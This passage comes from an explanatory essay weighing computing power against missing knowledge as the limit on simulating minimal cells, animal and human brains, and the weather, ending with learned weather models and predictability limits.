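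Biologists had a general idea of what 84 of the 149 genes did, such as the type of reaction involved, but no idea what the other 65 did. Danchin and Fang (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, soon proposed functions for many of these genes by asking, as an engineer might, what jobs a cell must do. JCVI-syn3A is a slightly larger version that grows faster and keeps a more regular shape. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* lists 91 of its 452 protein-coding genes as having unclear functions, and the cell can't live without 30 of those. In 2021 John Glass of JCVI put the number of genes with unknown functions in the minimal cell at 85 to 100, according to BioWorld's *Seven mostly unknown genes bring order to minimal genome cell division*.

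The latest count, in *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* (Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026), leaves roughly 42 of JCVI-syn3.0's 438 proteins unexplained. The paper starts with 56 unexplained proteins and predicts functions for about a quarter of them. It leaves out proteins whose general type is known, so the fair comparison is with the 65 that were completely unexplained in 2016. Progress over those ten years therefore looks slower than the fall from 149 suggests.

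They made these predictions by comparing the proteins' sequences and computed shapes with databases of known proteins. Computing can therefore reduce this kind of ignorance, although somebody still has to check the predictions in a laboratory. One of the proteins resembles a bacterial toxin, but mutations have replaced the parts that would make it work as one, and nobody knows why the cell dies without it.

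The simulation uses all 493 of JCVI-syn3A's genes, including those whose functions are unknown, and makes proteins from the 452 that code for them. But a modeller can't write a reaction for a protein without knowing or guessing what it does. A protein without a reaction can only use up materials and take up space, so the simulated cell would survive losing the gene for it even if the real cell would die.

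Scientists' knowledge of the other genes also has gaps. Researchers at JCVI's *Minimal Cell Workshop* in October 2026 pointed out that whole-cell models of JCVI-syn3A still leave out allosteric regulation, in which a molecule raises or lowers an enzyme's activity by attaching to it away from its active site. When the researchers added this regulation for just two enzymes, sudden jumps in the simulated metabolism became gentler. The simulation by Thornburg and colleagues also leaves out polysomes, groups of ribosomes that read the same RNA at once, so it produces too little of some large proteins.

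### Genes that matter only in combination

Some pairs of genes can do the same job, so deleting either one does little harm but deleting both kills the cell. Biologists call this synthetic lethality, and testing one gene at a time misses it. JCVI-syn3A's 493 genes form 121,278 pairs and about 19.8 million groups of three.

Baker's yeast, which has about 6,000 genes, gives some idea of how many pairs of genes interact. In 2016 Michael Costanzo, Charles Boone and their colleagues reported on more than 23 million double mutants, each with changes in two genes. They deleted genes that yeast can live without and weakened essential ones. Robots crossed the strains, and the researchers measured growth by colony size. If one change cuts growth to 80 per cent of normal and another to 70 per cent, the two together should cut it to 56 per cent unless the genes interact. The researchers counted an interaction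 when the double mutant grew clearly better or worse than this. About 550,000 pairs did worse and 350,000 did better, together roughly 4 per cent of the total.

At that rate, JCVI-syn3A would have nearly 5,000 interacting gene pairs. This estimate is rough because its designers removed most of its spare genes, and many of the remaining genes are individually essential.

A modeller doesn't need a separate rule for each interaction, either. If a model contains two routes to the same nutrient, the simulated cell will die when both are blocked, even if nobody thought of that case. So there may be far fewer missing rules than interactions where a missing rule could cause errors. But the model must contain both routes, and a biologist who has only deleted genes one at a time may not know that the second exists.

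### A thousand times more computing

The best evidence for a computing limit is the chromosome, which nearly doubled the simulation's running time until Maytin ran it on a separate GPU. Larger cells would need far more computing. A human cell with a volume of 2,000 cubic micrometres is about 60,000 times the size of JCVI-syn3A and takes about a day to divide. If the computing required rises in proportion to volume and time, simulating one division would take about 800,000 times as much, or 240 million GPU-hours. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs could do this in about 100 days if the work could be divided perfectly among them.

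Simulating a cell would take a great deal of computing power, but not an absurd amount. The bigger difficulty is that nobody knows what to put in the program. Breuer and colleagues count 1,780 protein-coding genes with unclear functions even in *E. coli*, one of the best-studied organisms.

With a thousand times more computing power, a simulation of JCVI-syn3A that now takes six days would take less than nine minutes. Researchers could try thousands of values for uncertain parameters, and might have caught the four-second mistake sooner. They could also simulate a quarter of the DNA's real movement instead of a four-thousandth, which might show why it clumps.

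With enough computing power, simulating a cell's molecules in fine detail might show what its unknown proteins do. *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell* (Stevens, Grünewald and colleagues, 2023) explains how to build such a model of JCVI-syn3A. A later version, in *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy*, has only half the real cell's diameter, to save computing. These simulations typically advance about 20 femtoseconds per step, so simulating 105 minutes would take about 3 × 10^17 steps. At a thousand steps a second, that would take ten million years, or 10,000 years on a computer a thousand times faster.

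Neither more computing power nor more knowledge would now do much to improve predictions of the average doubling time. Computing power may well be the limit on predicting the chromosome's movement. But knowledge would probably help more than computing power in predicting the effect of deleting a gene or adding a drug, because that effect may depend on a protein or a form of regulation that the model lacks.

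The modellers' recent work fits this. At the October workshop, Enguang Fu and colleagues presented new measurements of the cell's RNA. A third of the RNA that codes for proteins came from a single group of 21 neighbouring genes, and shrinking the genome had accidentally removed some of the switches that turn other genes on. The team has since changed the simulation's rules so that it copies neighbouring genes together, as the real cell does.

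## Simulated brains

A cell model can go wrong because it lacks a rule for a single protein. People who want to simulate brains hope to avoid this problem by modeling neurons and the synapses that join them while leaving out most of the chemistry inside, but nobody knows yet whether this will work.

In 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, held a workshop on what it would take to scan a human brain and run it on a computer. Sandberg and Bostrom turned the results into a roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). They argue that a modeller needs only a complete list of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part responds to the others. The simulated brain should then think, even if the modeller doesn't understand how.

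### How much computing does a brain need?

The computing power needed to simulate a brain depends on the level of detail. For each level, Sandberg and Bostrom multiplied the number of parts to simulate by the operations each part needs per step and by the number of steps per second. One level, for example, divides the brain's neurons into 10^15 small compartments. At 1,000 operations per compartment per step and 10,000 steps a second, simulating the brain at its natural speed takes 10^22 operations a second.

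| Level of detail | What the simulation tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | Average activity of 100 million groups | 50 | 10^15 |
| Spiking neurons | When each neuron fires | 8,000 | 10^18 |
| Electrophysiology | Voltages and currents within each neuron | 10,000 | 10^22 |
| Metabolism | Also the concentrations of small molecules | 1 million | 10^25 |
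| Proteins | Also the concentrations of proteins | 10 million | 10^26 |
| Protein complexes | Also the states of joined proteins | 100 million | 10^27 |
| Positions of complexes | Also where they are in the cell | 1 billion | 10^30 |
| Single molecules | Every molecule | 310 trillion | 10^43 |

(Their inputs for spiking neurons actually multiply to 10^19, but a factor of ten hardly matters on this scale.)

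The American supercomputer El Capitan performs about 1.7 × 10^18 operations a second and has about 5,400 terabytes of memory. It could easily simulate a brain at the level of groups of neurons. It is roughly fast enough to simulate one at the level of spiking neurons, but has too little memory. Simulating one second of a brain's electrophysiology would take it more than an hour and a half, if the data fitted in memory, and simulating one second at the level of single molecules would take over ten million times the age of the universe.

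Nobody knows how much computing power a brain simulation needs, because nobody knows how much detail it must include. Depending on the level of detail, computing power is either no obstacle or an insurmountable one. Most people at the workshop expected the necessary level to lie between spiking neurons and metabolism, which differ by a factor of ten million in the computing power they require. Two thought a simpler model would be enough, and two thought that protein complexes might matter, at least at first.

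Sandberg and Bostrom's hope of emulating a brain depends on what they call scale separation. In a computer chip, the electric currents and the logic they carry out are so different in scale that an emulator can copy the logic and ignore the currents. A turbulent fluid has no such gap because it has eddies of every size. A brain might have one at the level of the synapse, where a simple rule could replace the chemistry. If a brain has no such gap at any level, they accept that nobody will be able to emulate it.

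A faster computer could help to find how much detail a brain simulation needs, by simulating the same piece of brain at two levels of detail and comparing the results, but the more detailed model would have to be accurate first.

The roadmap also projects when a million dollars would buy enough computing speed to simulate a brain's spiking neurons. The date is 2019 if supercomputers kept improving at their usual rate, and 2042 on the slower trend for ordinary computers. The faster trend was much too optimistic, since a supercomputer like El Capitan costs about $600 million. Some forecasts of when AI will match people start from similar estimates of how much computing the brain does.

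### Would chaos raise the cost?

Sandberg and Bostrom point out that even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, and experimenters can influence an animal's decision by stimulating a single neuron. This suggests an argument for finer simulation. If tiny events in a brain can grow until they change what the animal does, a modeller can't safely leave them out and has to move down the table to a more detailed level. Going from electrophysiology to single molecules takes 10^21 times as much computing.

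But if the aim is to match a real brain moment by moment, chaos also means that the extra detail brings little benefit for the effort. If errors doubled every 50 milliseconds, making them a million times smaller would keep the simulation in step with the real brain for only about one more second.

Sandberg and Bostrom reply that an emulation doesn't need to keep matching the original brain. Brains are noisy, so a person who lived through the same moment twice might act differently the second time. An emulation is good enough if its errors are smaller than the brain's own noise, because it then does something the original might have done.

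This answer works well for random errors, which tend to cancel out across many neurons, but not for a missing mechanism that pushes many neurons the same way. For example, a tenth of a milligram of LSD changes what a person sees and thinks for hours, although the brain copes with random noise all the time. Whether modellers need to include more detail because of chaos depends on which small processes have systematic effects like this, and they can learn that only by studying biology.

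### A human brain in ten years

In July 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told a TED conference in Oxford that scientists could build a human brain in a computer within ten years. He already ran the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, which was simulating pieces of rat cortex, the outer layer of the brain, on a supercomputer. In 2013 the European Commission backed his larger plan, the Human Brain Project, which was to last ten years and cost about a billion euros.

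The next year hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's narrow aims and the way its leaders ran it. A mediation committee agreed with much of the criticism, and Markram lost his leading role. The project ended in September 2023 after spending about 600 million euros. It produced a detailed atlas of the human brain and shared computing tools, but did not simulate a human brain.

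Markram's Swiss project got further with rats. Its largest recent model has 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses, according to the 2025 review of brain emulation by Zanichelli and colleagues. A human brain has about 20,000 times as many neurons. The team had a supercomputer but no map of the wiring, so it had to infer the connections. A program filled the virtual tissue with copies of known neurons, connected them where their branches came close, and removed connections until the synapse density matched experimental measurements.

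The simulated tissue responded to touch on a whisker much as real tissue does. But as with models of the cell cycle, this match doesn't show that the wiring is right. Poor management is part of why the 2009 promise failed, but better managers with a bigger computer would still have had to guess the wiring.

### Five animals

Zanichelli and colleagues compare the state of the work on five animals, as of September 2025.

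| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once | Simulated so far | Computer needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete, in several animals | About half | Crawling towards food | A home computer |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | 70 to 80%, once a second | Eye movements, holding position in a current | No estimate |
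| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete | Most of the brain, mostly not cell by cell | Feeding, grooming, motion vision | One GPU |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre (0.2%) | Up to a million, twice a second | Pieces of cortex | A small cluster |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre (under a millionth) | About 100 with one probe | Human-sized networks with estimated wiring | A very large cluster |

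The zebrafish larva's brain is the easiest to record because the animal is transparent. One group filmed more than 70,000 neurons in a single fish for two hours while it watched moving patterns. The group is also mapping the same fish's wiring, and scientists rarely have both for one animal. But the neurons' fastest signals are about a hundred times too quick for this kind of filming to capture. Programs trained on the recording can predict the fish's brain activity a few seconds ahead, but they become less accurate as the forecast gets longer. Training one of them on two other fish first didn't help.

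The fruit fly is the best evidence that modellers can achieve a lot with wiring alone. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of about 127,000 of the fly's neurons. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and the predicted type of neurotransmitter determines whether the connection excites or inhibits. The team adjusted only one number, the overall strength of a synapse, so that strong stimulation of the sugar-sensing neurons made a feeding neuron fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

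The model then got 91 per cent of 164 experimental predictions right, including some about what happens when researchers silence particular neurons. Most of the predictions concerned feeding and grooming, which biologists already understood fairly well. The model is very unlike a fly in other ways; for example, its neurons stay silent until somebody stimulates them.

The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* reports similar successes in vision. Srinivas Turaga's team at the Janelia Research Campus gave 50 models the wiring of the fly's visual system and trained them to detect motion. The activity of the simulated neurons agreed almost entirely with 26 studies of living flies. But Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin at Stanford recorded from many types of visual neuron and found that types with similar wiring didn't necessarily respond alike. Clandinin compares wiring-based models to a pointillist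 painting, which gives a good overall picture but makes little sense one dot at a time. The neuroscientist Eve Marder adds that the fly's wiring map leaves out electrical synapses, through which current passes directly between neurons, so a modeller may miss many parallel routes through a circuit.

Recording every neuron is unrealistic in the mouse, because light scatters in brain tissue and microscopes can pick out single active neurons only in the top millimetre or so. Zanichelli and colleagues think that modellers will have to infer what mouse neurons do from their structure, using rules learned from smaller animals. There is some evidence that this could work, since in one part of the mouse cortex the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength.

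Simulations of the human brain are far more detailed than the data they are based on. In 2023 Wenlian Lu and colleagues used 14,012 GPUs to simulate 86 billion simple neurons in a simulation that ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. They estimated the wiring from brain scans in blocks three millimetres across, each containing a huge number of neurons. Their network had 47.8 trillion synapses, while a real brain has at least 100 trillion. After they tuned it to one person's brain scans, its simulated blood-flow signals correlated at 0.75 with the real ones across the cortex. This is a good fit, but Zanichelli and colleagues treat such work mostly as a demonstration that computers can handle a network this large.

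### Memory and missing data

Zanichelli and colleagues find that the main hardware problems in simulating large brains are now memory and the connections between chips. They estimate that simulating a mouse brain with fairly simple neurons takes about 10^14 operations a second, which a single modern GPU can manage. But the simulation also needs one to two terabytes of memory, and the best GPU they consider has 0.288 terabytes. Storing the model therefore takes four to seven GPUs, which must constantly exchange data about which neurons have fired.

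This problem has been getting worse. Every two years, chips' peak arithmetic speed has tripled, while the rate at which they read memory has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the rate at which they exchange data by a factor of 1.4. Over ten years, chips become 243 times faster at arithmetic but only about ten times faster at reading memory and about five times faster at exchanging data.

Better programming could greatly reduce the computation needed. Most simulations update every synapse 10,000 times a second, although a typical neuron in the cortex may fire only a few times a second. A program that updates a synapse only when a signal arrives can skip most of this work. This method saves less when many neurons fire at once, and it doesn't suit the most detailed neuron models, whose voltages change continuously.

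Zanichelli and colleagues see data as the deeper limit. Maps of wiring usually lack the molecular detail needed to tell how strong a synapse is or how easily a neuron fires. Recordings of an undisturbed brain don't provide the missing information, because if two neurons always fire together, one may be driving the other, or a third may be driving both. To find out, an experimenter has to switch one of them on or off and watch what happens.

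### Why nobody has emulated the worm

Biologists published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986, after 15 years of work. The network has about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 electrical ones, few enough for any home computer to simulate. A volunteer project called OpenWorm has been trying to build a virtual worm since 2011. In 2024 a Chinese team's model, BAAIWorm, steered a simulated body towards food in a realistic zigzag. But no model reproduces the worm's whole range of behaviour, and none has passed a broad set of tests against real worms.

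The main reason is that a wiring diagram doesn't show what the neurons do. Few of the worm's neurons fire the sharp spikes that most animals' neurons use. Many send smoothly varying signals instead, and each neuron's response depends on its own mix of ion channels. To measure this directly, a biologist has to cut open a worm and attach a tiny glass tube to one of its cells. The BAAIWorm team had these measurements for five types of neuron. They applied them to the other neurons in their 136-neuron model by grouping neurons with similar jobs, then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings.

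Much of the worm's signalling also bypasses its wiring. Its genes code for more than 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that can drift between neurons that share no synapse. Researchers used light to activate one neuron in each of 23,433 pairs and watched whether the other responded. The signals often took routes that the wiring diagram didn't predict. As of 2025, no simulation of the worm included neuropeptides.

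The worm's wiring is still not fully settled, although the original diagram dates from 1986. That diagram combined parts of several worms, and up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. Many of these differences may not matter, since the worms behave in much the same way, but nobody knows which ones do.

A modeller could train a program to predict the worm's recorded activity without simulating its biology. One team used recordings from 284 worms to make useful predictions about 14 seconds ahead. The team estimated that predicting two minutes ahead would require recordings from about 8,400 worms.

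This fits Allen and Greaves's complaint that a scan is of little use without knowledge of how each part behaves. But a lack of money and organisation has also slowed work on the worm. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and the worm data come from many laboratories in different formats. In 2023 a group of scientists proposed to measure how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs, which would take thousands of hours of experiments. That seems a modest effort for finding out which details an emulation needs.

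### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and looked for food, beside a flickering image of its brain. The company's chief executive said it had uploaded a fruit fly.

Eon had joined Shiu's brain model to an existing simulation of a fly's body. When the virtual fly's leg touches sugar, or dust settles on its antennae, the program activates the matching sensory neurons. It then runs the brain model for 15 milliseconds, reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands to the body, and translates that activity into an instruction such as "walk forward", "turn left" or "groom". The body moves, which changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats.

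However, the brain model doesn't move the legs. In a real fly, the nerve cord turns the brain's commands into steps. Eon's model has no nerve cord, so separate programs that can already produce walking and grooming movements control the legs. A few lines of code that made the body groom when dusty, eat when it touched sugar and otherwise walk would have produced a similar video.

The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to fit the pieces together. Turaga said that any random network connected to the body this way might produce a walking fly, and that Eon hadn't published enough detail to show that its network was better. Shiu, a co-author of the 2025 review and now Eon's head of engineering, partly agreed. He said Eon's simulation was "not a full blown copy of a fly"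 and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues posted a paper about a "digital sphinx", a virtual fly that walks just as convincingly with the brain of a worm.

The fly's body has 148 sensors, which measure the angles and movements of its legs and body. Brunton's team connected them at random to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, so a signal about a leg could end up in a neuron that normally detects smells. The signals then spread through a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons, with connections based on the real wiring. An artificial neural network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at 42 points on the fly's six legs. The researchers used deep reinforcement learning to train this last network to copy the recorded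 steps of real flies, but they didn't train the worm's brain.

A worm has no legs, and it has fewer neurons in total than a fly has motor neurons for its legs. But the trained network needed only varied signals that changed as the legs moved, which it learned to turn into steps. Brunton's team argues that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well.

The sphinx shows that realistic walking is weak evidence that a brain model is faithful if part of the system was trained to walk realistically. A better test is to make a change that the training didn't cover, such as silencing the same neuron in the model and in a living fly, and compare the results. Shiu's original model passed many tests of this kind, and those 164 predictions are better evidence for it than Eon's video.

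Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggests that modellers also scramble the wiring and see whether the virtual animal behaves the same way. If it does, the behaviour can't show whether the original wiring was right.

### A thousand times more computing for a worm or a person

The worm is a clear case of a knowledge limit, because a thousand times more computing power would change little. Suppose a modeller knew everything about the worm except whether each of its 5,000 chemical synapses was weak or strong. There would be 2^5,000 possible worms, or about 10^1,505, and a computer that could check a thousand times as many would still cover only a negligible fraction of them. Real fitting programs use much more efficient searches, but many possible worms fit the existing recordings about equally well. Measuring how each neuron responds, and how signals travel outside the synapses,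 would rule out most of these.

The human brain is harder to judge. A thousand times more computing would let Lu's simulation run 8 to 15 times faster than a real brain, but its wiring would still be an estimate. Extra computing would be more useful for tracing neurons in brain images. Experts had checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells in the best-known cubic millimetre of human brain when the data came out. A recent AI system can reportedly make this checking 84 times faster. But scanning the rest of the brain would still take about 30,000 electron microscopes ten years at current speeds.

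Even a complete scan wouldn't show the neurons firing, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect that nobody will ever record every neuron in a living human brain. If scientists can't learn to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure, this part of the knowledge limit may be intrinsic.

If biologists supplied all the missing facts, whether today's computers could simulate the brain would depend on the detail required. If simple spiking neurons were enough, existing clusters could probably run the simulation at close to the brain's natural speed, so knowledge is the limit in that case, as it is for the worm. But if the states of protein complexes mattered, El Capitan would take about 19 years to simulate one second of thought, even if it had enough memory, so we would still need a much better computer.

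## Weather and climate forecasts

The main laws of the atmosphere fit on one page, whereas nobody can write down all the rules of a brain. These laws are the Navier–Stokes equations for a fluid on a rotating planet, the conservation of mass and energy, and the gas law, which links pressure, density and temperature. Physicists knew all of them by about 1890. So if any large prediction is limited only by computing power, predicting the atmosphere should be.

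### The steps of a forecast

A forecast starts with observations from satellites, balloons, aircraft, ships and ground stations. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) puts the number used in forecasts each day at about ten million. These observations still leave big gaps, especially in the winds over the tropics.

To fill the gaps, forecasters combine the observations with their own latest short-range forecast, a step called data assimilation. Suppose the forecast for a hilltop was 10°C, with a typical error of 1 degree, and a thermometer there reads 12°C, with a typical error of 2 degrees. The best estimate weights each figure by one over its squared error, so the forecast counts four times as much as the thermometer. The result is (4 × 10 + 12)/5 = 10.4°C, with a typical error of about 0.9 degrees, which is smaller than either original error.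 Weather centres do something similar for the whole atmosphere at once, searching for a starting state from which the model best matches all the observations over several hours.

The computer then solves the equations on a grid. In 2015 the best model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) divided the atmosphere into two million columns about 16 km apart and forecast ten days in 1,440 ten-minute steps. The centre also runs an ensemble, a set of about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states, to see how far they diverge.

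Single clouds are usually too small for a weather model's grid to represent, so modellers use rules called parametrisations, like the cumulus rules that made forecasts of Hurricane Sandy differ. These estimate how clouds and turbulence heat, moisten and stir the air from the average conditions in a column. A weather model is therefore partly a coarse-grained model. A finer grid would let modellers drop some of these rules, but others are poor mostly because scientists don't understand the processes well enough, including some inside clouds.

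A gap in the observations can spoil a forecast for a place thousands of kilometres away. Bauer and his co-authors describe a six-day forecast for Europe that went badly wrong in February 2014. Researchers traced the error to the tropical eastern Pacific, where there were few wind measurements. When they reran the forecast and kept that region close to its true state, about half of the error over Europe disappeared.

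### Richardson's forecast

In 1922, the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson published his attempt to calculate the weather by hand. He had spent about two years on the calculation, working between ambulance runs in France during the First World War. It produced twenty numbers for how the weather changed over six hours at two points in Germany on 20 May 1910. One was a rise in air pressure near Munich of 145 hectopascals, about a seventh of its normal value, but the actual pressure hardly changed.

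In *The Origins of Computer Weather Prediction and Climate Modeling*, Lynch describes programming a computer with Richardson's method and data and getting the same pressure change of 145 hectopascals, which showed that Richardson's arithmetic had not caused the error. When Lynch filtered the data to bring the winds and pressures into balance, the same equations gave a change of less than 1 hectopascal.

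The pressure at the ground comes from the weight of the air above, so it rises when more air flows into that column than out. Normally these flows nearly cancel, because air that flows in at one height flows out at another. The change in pressure is therefore a small difference between large numbers, and an error of 10 per cent in the wind can make the calculated change a hundred times too big. In Richardson's data, air flowed into all five layers of the column at once.

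Richardson blamed the wind data and thought there were too few balloon stations. He was only partly right, as Lynch explains in *Richardson’s forecast*. Stations closer together would have made the forecast worse, because the same wind error over a shorter distance means a larger error in the inflow. Correcting the winds alone would not have been enough either, because winds that are out of balance with the pressures produce fast waves in the model that make the pressure swing wildly.

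The Austrian meteorologist Max Margules had shown in 1904 that this way of calculating pressure was hopelessly sensitive to errors. He concluded that forecasting the weather was immoral and bad for a meteorologist's character. The Met Office library in London had held a copy of his paper since 1905, but Richardson, who joined the Met Office in 1913, seems never to have seen it.

Richardson did think that the amount of arithmetic made forecasting impractical. He hoped one day to see people "advance the computations faster than the weather advances", and imagined a hall of 64,000 human computers doing the calculations. Even they would only have about kept pace with the weather, according to *Before 1955*, a history of early weather models. Richardson was right that a forecast is useless if it arrives after the weather, but with the same data, a faster computer would still have produced the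 wrong forecast.

The first forecasts by electronic computer came in 1950. The American meteorologist Jule Charney had simplified the equations to exclude the fast waves, which made the balance problem much easier and allowed longer time steps. Even with this help from theory, ENIAC, the only computer available, took about 24 hours to forecast 24 hours ahead.

### A day per decade

Bauer and colleagues estimate that forecasts three to ten days ahead have since improved by about one day per decade. A six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. Over the same period, computing power grew about tenfold every five years, so each extra day came with a hundredfold increase in computing.

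It also came with new satellites, better cloud rules and better data assimilation. Källén and Magnusson (2013), in *Factors influencing skill improvements in the ECMWF forecasting system*, tried to separate these contributions for about 30 years of forecasts. They used past forecasts that ECMWF had rerun with one fixed version of its system, so any improvement from year to year came only from having more observations. They found that a better model contributed most and that better starting states contributed a lot around 2000. Extra observations contributed less, but the comparison began after satellites were already in use and covered only the middle of the atmosphere outside the tropics.

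"A better model" includes both finer grids, which take computing power, and better physics, which takes knowledge. The regression of forecast skill on computing power couldn't separate the two either. Bauer and colleagues think the shares are hard to measure because the parts depend on one another. For example, more accurate physics makes the model agree better with the observations, so the centre can use more of them.

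Forecasts for the southern hemisphere used to be much worse than those for the northern hemisphere, because the south is mostly ocean and has few weather stations. They caught up after 1999, and Bauer and colleagues credit new assimilation methods that made better use of satellite data. The improvement required new observations from satellites, a mathematical method for using them, and a supercomputer to run that method.

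Something similar happened in November 2024, when ECMWF made its biggest single improvement to ensemble forecasts of the upper air since 2011. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that the upgrade included a new use of temperatures measured two metres above the ground, a new way to represent uncertainty in the model's rules, and a finer grid for part of the assimilation.

### Learned weather models

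GraphCast, a neural network that Google DeepMind published in 2023, forecasts the weather without solving the equations of motion. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. It then uses that prediction as input for the next step, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps.

GraphCast learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather known as a reanalysis. ECMWF made ERA5 by running one version of its physics-based model and assimilation system over decades of old observations, which produced a complete hourly picture of the atmosphere. The small version of GraphCast has 36.7 million parameters and was trained on data from 1979 to 2015. Training the full version took about four weeks on 32 of Google's AI chips, but the trained model can produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip. Bauer (2024), in *What if?*, describes the computing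 needed to run such models as negligible and expects weather centres to use most of their computing power for training and for the reanalyses that training requires.

ECMWF put its own learned model, AIFS, into daily use in February 2025 and added an ensemble version that July. Haiden and Chevallier report that its forecast errors several days ahead are typically 5 to 15 per cent smaller than those of the physics-based model. AIFS predicts the positions of tropical cyclones better but tends to underestimate their strength.

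AIFS achieves this with a grid spacing of about 31 km, while the physics-based model uses 9 km. Both start from the same estimate of the atmosphere, so the difference must come from their rules. The physics-based model must therefore contain errors that a program can learn to avoid from past data, without a finer grid. However, a low average error can make some learned models look better than they are. When a storm's position is uncertain, a model can reduce its squared error by predicting a weak, blurred storm over a wide area.

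Google DeepMind's models now lead in hurricane forecasting. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its three-day cyclone forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, an advance that would normally take about a decade. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that by September 2026 DeepMind's model had predicted that year's storm tracks more accurately than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the next month, conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's correctly predicted Florida from the start.

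Most learned models still depend on the physics-based system for their training data and for the starting state of each forecast. In *Implementation of AIFS v2*, Clare, Hahner and colleagues found that when ECMWF changed how it estimated the starting state, the first version of AIFS's errors in temperatures near the ground grew by up to 20 per cent. They retrained the model on data from the new system, and ECMWF switched to the retrained model and the new system on the same day in May 2026. ECMWF also stopped running GraphCast and other outside models it had been testing.

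This dependence may weaken. Gizmodo's *Google DeepMind Just Rolled Out Its Most Accurate AI Global Weather Model* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's latest model, WeatherNext 3, learns directly from observations, including raw satellite data.

### The two-week limit

In 1966 Charney and his colleagues reported that errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. Extrapolating from this, they put the limit of detailed weather forecasts at about two weeks.

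Three years later the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a reason to think that better measurements could not extend this limit far. In the formula for the forecast horizon, each halving of the initial error adds the same number of days. Lorenz argued that in the atmosphere each halving adds less time than the one before, because errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones. An error in a single cloud can spoil the forecast of a thunderstorm within hours, and the error then spreads to larger weather systems over days.

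Suppose an error takes five days to spread from features half the size of the largest weather systems to the largest systems themselves. In one standard theory of turbulence, each earlier doubling in size takes only 0.63 times as long as the next. The total time is then

5 + 5 × 0.63 + 5 × 0.63² + … = 5/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days

The sum stays below 13.5 days no matter how many terms it has. Observing ever smaller features would extend the forecast by hours, then minutes, then seconds. If the real atmosphere works this way, the limit on forecasting is intrinsic to the atmosphere.

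Lorenz's 1969 model left out important processes, as he later acknowledged. More realistic simulations give somewhat longer limits: about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. The limit also depends on what is being predicted. Bauer and colleagues put it at hours or days for small-scale events, about a month for large weather patterns, and about a season for unusual conditions in the global circulation.

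### Forecasts with hindsight

Two meteorologists at the University of Washington have challenged the two-week limit. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) asked whether any starting state would have led GraphCast to the right weather much further ahead. They ran GraphCast from the ERA5 estimate of the atmosphere at 732 times, two for every day of 2020, and compared each forecast with what happened next. A computer can work backwards through a neural network to find how each number in the starting state affects the later error, so they adjusted the state slightly to reduce that error and ran the forecast again. They repeated this hundreds of times, first to match two days of weather, then five, and eventually 14.

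The adjusted states cut the ten-day error by 86 per cent on average, and each of the 732 forecasts improved by at least 77 per cent. For 61 of the dates, Vonich and Hakim used more precise arithmetic and matched 32 days of weather. These forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept some measurable skill for 33.

However, nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because adjusting the state for 1 March requires data on the weather of the following days. Vonich and Hakim also tried adding the average of all 732 adjustments to every starting state. A forecaster could do this without hindsight if the average were calculated from earlier years, but in their test it reduced the error by only 1 to 2 per cent.

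The results could still show that the atmosphere is predictable for a month in principle, if the adjusted states are closer to the truth. Vonich and Hakim have some evidence that they are. The adjustments are about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state, and on average they strengthen the circulation of air between the tropics and subtropics, which balloon measurements suggest is too weak in ERA5.

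A starting state closer to the truth should also improve other models' forecasts. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, a learned model from Huawei, the average improvement peaked at 21 per cent on the fourth day, when GraphCast's was 62 per cent. Pangu-Weather was at some disadvantage, because it takes the state at only one of GraphCast's two starting times and has no input for vertical wind. Even so, much of the adjustment probably compensated for GraphCast's own errors.

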